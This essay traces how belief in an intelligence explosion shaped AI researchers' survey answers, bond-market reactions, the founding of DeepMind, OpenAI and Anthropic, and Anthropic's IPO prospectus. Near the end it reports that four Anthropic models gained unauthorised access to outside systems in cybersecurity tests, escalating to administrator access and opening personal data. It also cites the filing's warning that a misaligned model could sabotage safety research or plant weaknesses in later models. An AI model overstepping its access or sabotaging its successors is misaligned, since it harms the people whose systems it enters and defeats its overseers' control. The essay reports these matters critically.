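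But the net optimists were less fearful than the rest. Among them, 48 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, while the overall figures imply that about 78 per cent of the others did. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because each person's probabilities had to add up to 100, so more hope left less room for fear. A fairer test would compare people who expect an explosion with people who doubt it. If the premise contributes to both camps' views, believers should give more weight to both extremes and less to the middle. The overlap figures can't settle that, because they don't separate believers from doubters.

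There is one piece of weak evidence that the two camps hold the same belief. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average probabilities that respondents gave to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell slightly, as they would if some respondents had become less convinced that AI would change much. The evidence is weak because the medians did not change and the later survey covered more conferences.

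*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, offers contrary evidence. Tech Brew (2025) reported that respondents who thought human-level general AI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. So among ordinary researchers, belief in powerful AI seems to go with enthusiasm more often than with dread. But the inevitability of human-level AI is a weaker claim than an intelligence explosion, and someone who expects more benefits than risks can still take a small chance of disaster seriously.

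The London team also asked respondents to write down what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not the main answer. This is compatible with the earlier survey. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent may well name disinformation first, because it is already happening.

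Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about the field's basic concepts. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. This could be because the arguments persuade those who study them, as catastrophists can claim, but it is just as likely that people who are already worried choose to study them.

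### Newer evidence

Grace wrote in a forum thread that the results of a 2024 survey wave "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Other groups have published more recent evidence.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier laboratories and nine were academics. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Yet in 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. One laboratory researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" that somebody will one day switch on self-improvement, and expected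 something much more gradual.

The sample leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety. They invited 182 people, of whom 157 did not take part. The interviews are more useful for explaining disagreements than for estimating how many people hold each view.

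The main disagreement was between researchers at the laboratories, who mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, and academics, who more often expected to need new breakthroughs. One participant said academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", whereas laboratory staff said their leaders encouraged such discussions. Each group had an explanation for the other's mistake. The laboratory researchers had watched earlier objections fail from close up, and the sceptics replied that companies which depend on investors' money have good reason to exaggerate. Believers also leave universities to join the laboratories, which would widen the gap even if neither workplace changed anybody's mind.

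By July 2026, many employees of AI laboratories were willing to say publicly that they took the premise seriously. The first paragraph of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, says that AI could create "a dramatically better future", that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that progress will then accelerate beyond human control. This is the best single piece of evidence that the same premise can support both hope and fear. But the signatories call the size of the acceleration hard to predict, so they have endorsed a serious possibility rather than a forecast.

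Forecasters outside the laboratories were more cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the automation of AI research. The median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. That is a rise of about 40 per cent, and hardly anyone who expected an intelligence explosion before then would predict so little.

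The panel underestimated progress on a hard programming benchmark, so its caution doesn't prove that an explosion won't happen. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. By spring 2026 experts and skilled amateur forecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

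Researchers' opinions about the speed of AI progress may have shifted too. In a 2023 survey, 35 per cent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

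The belief has also spread to people who belong to neither camp. Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expected systems resembling human-level general AI within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards.

### Interest rates as a test

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at what people do with their money rather than what they are willing to say in surveys. They argued that expecting either a boom or a catastrophe would raise today's real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

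People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, and some of those who expect to be richer will borrow against their future income. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives the same explanation.

A simplified version of the standard equation makes the symmetry clear:

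real interest rate = ρ + γg + p

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected yearly growth in what they consume, γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, ordinary growth of 2 per cent with no risk of extinction gives a rate of 3 per cent. The rate rises to 11 per cent if people come to expect growth of 10 per cent, or if growth stays at 2 per cent but they see an 8 per cent chance of extinction each year.

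The interest rate therefore responds to what boosters and catastrophists have in common, not to what they disagree about. But people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down rather than up.

### What happened to bond prices

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025) that long-term yields on US government bonds typically fell by more than ten basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields, the returns that bonds offer at their current price, should have risen if the new models had convinced investors that AI will transform the world.

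In an early version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) concluded that investors had lowered their hopes for growth, their fear of extinction, or both. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered "No" to the question in its title. In a later version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi added greater uncertainty as a possible cause, in a passage that himaginary (2025) quotes in *市場は転換的なAIを信じているのか?*.

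The newest version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) makes the flat "No" harder to defend. It extends the study to 30 releases from four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields still fell and stayed lower for weeks, including yields on inflation-protected bonds, which track real rates. But the falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, according to a crowdsourced forecast. If disappointment had caused the falls, they should have clustered around the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi now think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously.

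The bond investor PIMCO suggests that good news about AI lowers yields because people save more as a precaution and because investors expect AI to improve the government's finances. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, which is close to Cowen's hope that AI will prevent a fiscal crisis. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, economists including Howard Kung and James Paron also doubt that falling yields are a bad sign for AI's effect on growth.

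None of these explanations requires investors to expect an intelligence explosion. In the equation above, a change of a tenth of a point in yields corresponds to an equal change in expected growth or in the yearly risk of extinction. If investors had adopted either camp's forecast, yields would have risen, and by much more than a tenth of a point.

Bond prices are limited evidence of what investors believe, though. A movement on release day shows that investors changed their minds, not what they thought before, so an investor who was already convinced might do nothing. The price also averages the views of everyone who trades, weighted by money, so a small group of firm believers could have too little effect to notice. Catastrophists in particular may have little reason to trade on their belief, because a bet on the end of the world pays out only if other investors come to share the fear while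 there is still time to spend the winnings.

### Who shares what

The evidence supports the two-sides charge for one part of the AI world and contradicts it for most of the rest.

| Group | Shares the belief? | Shares the ancestry? | Gains if the public believes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories' leaders and many of their researchers | Yes, with varying confidence | Often | Yes, though it also invites regulation |
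| Catastrophists such as Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes, in influence |
| Andreessen | Only in part, on the evidence of Brennan's list | Yes | Mixed, because fear brings regulation |
| Academic AI researchers | Many accept that it is possible, and fewer expect it | Seldom | Little |
| Huang and other boosters who see ordinary technology | No | Seldom | Mixed |
| Torres | No | Yes, as a former longtermist | No |

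The belief is strongest inside the frontier laboratories and among the people who most fear them. These two groups hold nearly the same view of where AI is going and how fast, and many of the laboratories' staff share the fear.

Torres is the clearest case of ancestry without belief, having left longtermism convinced that it was dangerous.

Many investors probably stand to gain from the belief in superintelligence without sharing it, although nobody can count them from public statements. One of Yglesias's normalizers might own shares in an AI company, regard superintelligence as this decade's hype, and still make money if other buyers take it seriously. That investor has no reason to correct those buyers before selling.

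## How the belief led to the founding of the laboratories

DeepMind, the oldest of today's frontier laboratories, got most of its initial funding from a billionaire who worried that superintelligence would take too long to arrive. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were more afraid that somebody careless or power-hungry would build it first.

### DeepMind, 2010

In August 2010, Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist who had once designed video games, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a program that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the talk was largely a pretext to meet Peter Thiel, who funded the conference.

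He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million, according to a New York Times report that Business Insider summarises. Hodson puts the investment at £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, nearly the same amount at 2010 exchange rates.

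Thiel's reasons were those of a booster. At the previous year's Summit he had said he feared a robot uprising less than a Singularity that came too late, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. By late 2012 he had stopped investing in DeepMind, which he thought had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company.

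Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had made a fortune from Skype, invested in AI companies because he feared AI. He had doubted that it was dangerous until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn said he invested to "displace money that doesn't care".

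Tallinn wrote in a forum thread, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, that he took no part in the company's first funding round, though people often describe him as a founding investor. His fund joined the next two rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. A stake that small can't have displaced much money from less careful investors. Any influence he had probably came from his seat on DeepMind's board.

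Legg shared Tallinn's fear. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky created. Torres quotes this in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* and adds that Legg had earlier contributed to Yudkowsky's mailing list, where topics included ways to accelerate the Singularity.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis, though not part of the Singularity crowd, agreed with them that a single project in sole control had the best chance of making AI safe. He imagined an elite team working in seclusion, like the physicists of the Manhattan Project. When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, he tried to protect this plan. Hodson's anonymous sources describe a contract that would put any AGI under an ethics board that included all three DeepMind founders, so that Google couldn't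 take control of it alone. But the contract could not stop anyone outside Google from starting a second project.

### OpenAI, 2015

Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it before Google did, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. He also distrusted Larry Page, one of Google's founders, who thought it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans, and then helped start a competitor, OpenAI, which left DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis feeling double-crossed.

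Musk later fell out with his co-founders and sued, and the case produced an unusually good record of what the founders had been thinking. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes trial exhibits that go back to 2015, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the emails.

Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, proposed the project that became OpenAI to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The same year he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably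 the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Musk insisted that OpenAI announce a commitment of $1 billion, because a figure like $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," but he did not cover the shortfall. OpenAI's account, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), puts Musk's donations to the non-profit at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. The total, roughly $135 million, is about a seventh of the sum announced. OpenAI published these figures during its legal fight with Musk, but they are specific enough that he could have disputed them if they were badly wrong.

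Self-improvement comes up only briefly in these emails. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly could increase the danger, and pointed him to an essay on the subject. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, summarized the essay's argument for the others. If a "hard" (fast) takeoff is possible and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup."

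OpenAI was telling the public something different. That March its co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for Wired, which had asked whether it was safest to put advanced AI in as many hands as possible. Brockman thought that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This works if takeoff is slow enough for several projects to remain about equal. In the hard takeoff that Sutskever had described two months earlier, one project would get far ahead of the others, so OpenAI was relying on two different views of how AI would develop.

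Most of the emails are about Google, salaries and chips. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because he thought its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that a charity could not pay for the computers they needed. Sutskever expected the hardware for AGI to cost less than $10 billion in the end. He thought computers could be fast enough within four years and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four years more. He also predicted, wrongly, that AI would have "completely solved" robotics by 2020.

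His forecasts appeared in a request for money, so he had a reason to be optimistic. But he was writing privately to people who knew the field, and the plans he included, for many more chips and a much larger staff, make sense only if he believed the forecasts.

The attempt to turn OpenAI into a business then broke down over who would control it. According to the timeline that OpenAI (2024) published to rebut Musk's lawsuit, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email of 20 September 2017: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They said it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk left the board in February 2018. An exhibit in The Tech Emails Files shows that he told his former partners in December 2018 that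 OpenAI had no chance of being relevant and that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis".

### The Open Philanthropy grant

OpenAI was 15 months old when it received its best-known grant from people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation guided by effective altruism, recommended $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and in response Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership.

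According to the grant page, the money mattered less than the partnership. Open Philanthropy thought that AI would matter most as a cause if it transformed the world within about 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than organisations that studied the risks without doing leading research. In the same year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years for Yudkowsky's institute, an eighth of the OpenAI grant. The difference partly reflected OpenAI's expected influence, but Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the institute's research.

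This reasoning requires only that transformative AI might come fairly soon and that the people who build it will greatly influence its effects. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Open Philanthropy also disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI widely, and thought that keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer.

OpenAI and Open Philanthropy were already close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They don't prove favouritism, but they make it harder to tell which side influenced the other.

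### Anthropic, 2021, and Safe Superintelligence, 2024

In 2021 Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not focused enough on safety, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. Some years earlier, Amodei had said in an interview that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and that people should take this seriously at least as an unlikely outcome.

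Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the plan, and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Salon puts his share at $25 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to effective altruist causes, also invested. Concern about safety drew Anthropic's founders and first backers together more clearly than it did those of the other three laboratories.

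Tallinn had mixed feelings even as he paid. He thought it was "great to have this safety-focused thing", but he also told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone go faster. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's institute and by then worked at Open Philanthropy.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure couldn't rush it. It also said it would advance its AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By September it had raised $1 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, the firm of the booster Marc Andreessen. DeepMind, too, had a founder who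 had thought hard about the danger and took money from people who were mainly hopeful.

### Why careful people compete

Vinge had argued in 1993 that banning superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. Altman's email of 2015 starts from the same thought and adds a plan. The full argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, whether or not careful people do.
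2. Whoever builds it first will decide what happens to everyone else.
3. Careful people would handle that position better than careless ones.
4. So careful people should build it first.

For anyone who accepts the first three steps, a more frightening forecast strengthens the case for joining the race, because the more dangerous superintelligence is, the more it matters who builds it. People who think AI is an ordinary technology can leave it to Google without worrying.

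The belief that somebody would build AGI anyway was partly self-fulfilling, because each laboratory founded on it made AGI more likely to be built. In 2010 DeepMind had few serious rivals, and a handful of people could conceivably have agreed to go slowly.

The second step depends on rapid progress, since a short lead matters little if progress is gradual. The founders rarely argued for this step in writing. They worried about a "dictatorship" or "one mind to rule the world" and assumed that a winner could impose that kind of rule.

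To accept the third step, people have to judge their own character, and the founders of each new laboratory judged themselves more favourably than they judged the previous one. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be the single careful project. Musk and Altman thought a project under Google was too dangerous to leave alone. Amodei's group thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Some of them may have been right, but none of them could use the argument to check, because a group that was wrong about itself would have found it just as convincing.

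Even a group that really is more careful can raise the risk of catastrophe by entering. Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one would have a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company joins in and is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both companies less careful and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 20 per cent again. If competition adds more than that, the careful company's entry has increased the risk.

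Brockman saw this danger and wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. OpenAI's charter, published that April, promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The promise addresses the right problem, but OpenAI can easily avoid keeping it because OpenAI decides for itself which rivals are safety-minded and how close they are.

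In at least one case, the mere presence of a careful competitor seems to have sped up the race. Mallaby reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. If both accounts are right, Anthropic held back as its founders intended, but the race still sped up because OpenAI expected Anthropic to release its chatbot soon. Mallaby thinks the incentives for caution "crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, and Hassabis told him five months later that "this is wartime."

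### Did catastrophists start the race?

Torres argues in Salon that without the doomers there probably wouldn't be a race to build AGI. The article's strongest evidence comes from Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Torres concedes that Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who hates the result, but the emails and the story of the Summit support much of what Altman said.

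The claim is strongest for Anthropic and weakest for DeepMind. Yudkowsky's conference gave Hassabis the chance to meet Thiel, but Hassabis had planned the meeting for a year and was looking for about £2 million. Someone that determined might have found the money elsewhere, perhaps later. Torres allows for this, writing that DeepMind might not have got off the ground "or at least not when it did", and the weaker claim about timing is much easier to defend.

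The success of deep learning is the main rival explanation. In 2012 a neural network that Sutskever had helped to build as a student beat older methods of recognising images by a wide margin, and large companies began hiring people who understood how it worked. This can't explain the founding of DeepMind, which was already two years old, but it explains why Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company and why so much money was available for AI by 2015. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that the previous five years had shown neural networks to be "right all along", once computers were fast enough.

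Big technology companies would certainly have kept building better AI without help from catastrophists. In 2017 OpenAI estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. Google researchers also published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. In 2018 Google submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Early that year the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google, which could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

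But most of those companies were not trying to build superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016 and said that machines would remain subservient unless people really messed something up. According to Mallaby, Hassabis turned down Facebook's offer for DeepMind, which was higher than Google's, because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Page was an exception. He had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. On this evidence, catastrophists did not create the competition to build useful AI, but they and a few boosters helped give it the far more ambitious goal of superintelligence, years before most of the industry took that goal seriously.

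Ordinary ambition also played a part, and the founders sometimes said so. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their September 2017 email that the hope of financial return had made them slow to object to Musk's terms. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Hassabis wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. When Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued research he expected governments to use to terrorise people, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

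Money alone poorly explains why the early staff joined. OpenAI first offered each member of its founding team $175,000 a year, plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. One of the researchers it hired had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the day after it launched, because it had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers. People who wanted only to get rich had better options in 2015. There may have been no better option for people who wanted to be important, since few employers could offer them a chance to decide the future of humanity.

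Someone who believes that the first superintelligence will decide everything has a respectable reason to want control of it, so ambition and fear are hard to separate. Musk could have demanded control of OpenAI because he was afraid of Hassabis, because he likes being in control, or both, and his emails would look much the same.

Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* disagrees, pointing out that countries have agreed on nuclear treaties even when they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now, and that Musk and Altman entered the race for reasons that had little to do with China. The reviewer is right that inevitability needs an argument. But nuclear treaties are a poor guide to what would have happened in 2015, when few governments were paying attention and a group of start-up founders couldn't have bound Google to any agreement.

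### Defending the strategy and regretting it

The safety advocates who funded laboratories usually defend the decision as a way to gain influence. *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview with Tallinn on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, gives two reasons for his investments. He wanted to support the teams most likely to make AI safe, and to have a say in companies that might take too much risk.

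Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board gave him little influence over its structure. In September 2017, six months after the grant, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis passed on news from Altman that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan to become a for-profit company. Karnofsky had apparently suggested that OpenAI might get a larger donation if it stayed a charity, and Altman mentioned $100 million, though nothing was firm. OpenAI announced a profit-making arm in March 2019, before the three-year grant ended. Karnofsky may have changed his mind by then, and the new arm capped what investors could earn. Still, a $30 million grant, worth a few months of a large laboratory's budget, could not give a donor much leverage once OpenAI needed billions.

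Tallinn came to regret his approach, telling Semafor in April 2023 that "Plan A failed." A month earlier, Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which was organised by an institute he had co-founded. Jack Clark said that Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

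Others stayed without being hopeful. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* describes the "doomer accelerationist", who works at a large AI laboratory, expects the work to kill everyone, and thinks speeding it up is the best or only available response. On good days, such people hope that more capable AI will help them learn to control it. The essay is a polemical sketch and doesn't estimate how many people fit the description, but their position follows from the first step of the argument, because if somebody will build superintelligence anyway, leaving the laboratory saves nobody.

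The best evidence for the strategy came in September 2026, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and Altman and Musk both responded favourably. They would have had less reason to listen to someone who had spent the previous decade outside the industry. Torres would reply that the laboratories wouldn't have needed to slow down if so many worried people hadn't joined the race. Both points can be true, and whether the influence was worth the added competition depends on whether the laboratories do slow down and how much time they have already lost to their rivalry.

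## How the belief raised money from investors and donors

By 2026 Anthropic needed far more money than worried philanthropists could supply, and on 26 October it asked the public to invest. A company that wants to list on an American stock exchange must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to buyers. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity". The rest of the prospectus presents both the booster's case and the catastrophist's case to investors.

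The booster's case rests on automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sums up Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic had used the phrase in June for the last stage of a timeline in *When AI builds itself*. At first, its staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots. Later, agents wrote whole files, and now they take on hours of work at a time. In the last stage, which has no date, agents would be able to build and train new models themselves. In May, Jack Clark told Axios that there was a better than 60 per cent chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

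Anthropic's prospectus includes the catastrophist's case in its risk factors, the section that lists dangers to the investment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its admission that people "within our organization" share this concern. Anthropic also connects the danger to self-improvement. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models' training.

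A week later, Anthropic strengthened the wording. Its amended filing of 2 November added a sentence saying the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the definition requires progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this definition.

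According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amendment, Anthropic said that no existing model had crossed the threshold. But the company admitted that it had once noticed a large acceleration in its research only after it had happened. It also said that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

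This promise is hard to reconcile with the business plan. If Anthropic must automate its research to keep up, human oversight could slow it down when speed matters most, and a less careful rival could skip the oversight. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not limit its pace alone and wants any limits to apply to the whole industry. Investors are therefore funding a company that says it needs self-improvement to survive and also wants a rule that would restrain it.

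### What the warnings are worth

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing are unusually long. They run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They take up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's take up 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

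The length of a prospectus's risk warnings is poor evidence that the company believes them, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. A lawyer who thought extinction very unlikely might still advise a company to mention it, especially if its chief executive has publicly put the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 per cent. IT之家 mentions another explanation from sceptics, who say a prospectus is also an advertisement.

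Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic plays down the danger. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, which Mowshowitz attributes to Anthropic wanting to sound like a normal company. Both complaints could be fair, since a company can exaggerate how capable its AI will become while understating how hard it will be to control.

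The specific admissions are more informative than the general warnings because they are embarrassing and don't help to sell shares. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

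The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported in September, before the prospectus was public, that Anthropic would also tell investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. Neither statement makes the shares more attractive to investors who want either safety or profits.

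### The pitch of 2023

In April 2023 TechCrunch published details of a fundraising document in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years. Anthropic told investors that AI models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The sentence doesn't give a cause for the lead. Self-improvement could produce one, but a company could also pull ahead by spending its revenue on more chips. In industries where nobody expects an intelligence explosion, companies also gain leads by reinvesting revenue.

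The prediction that the maker of 2025's best model would be out of reach looks wrong so far among the leading companies, because the lead has changed hands too easily. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, once seen as the underdog, had recently overtaken OpenAI "on multiple fronts". By the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI and others, partly because users disliked several of its models.

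A weaker version of the prediction has held up better. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the leading laboratories in 2023 and still are, and the cost of joining them has risen enormously. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing, 28 times what it was seeking in 2023. That cost could keep newcomers out even if self-improvement never gives anyone a lasting lead. The prediction also covered the cycles after 2026, so one of the leaders could still pull away.

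But the deadline seems to be moving. In 2023 the models of 2025 and 2026 were supposed to decide who won the race, but by 2026 the deciding step was said to be closing the loop. An investor who has heard both claims has some reason to discount the second.

### Why extinction doesn't put investors off

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold 980 million shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, calls it the largest share offering in history and notes that the $83 price was above the earlier range of $70 to $78. The shares closed their first day at $97.17.

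In September, after Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, Peck (2026) asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating firm S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Sarma answered "No" and added that the question doesn't usually come up in meetings.

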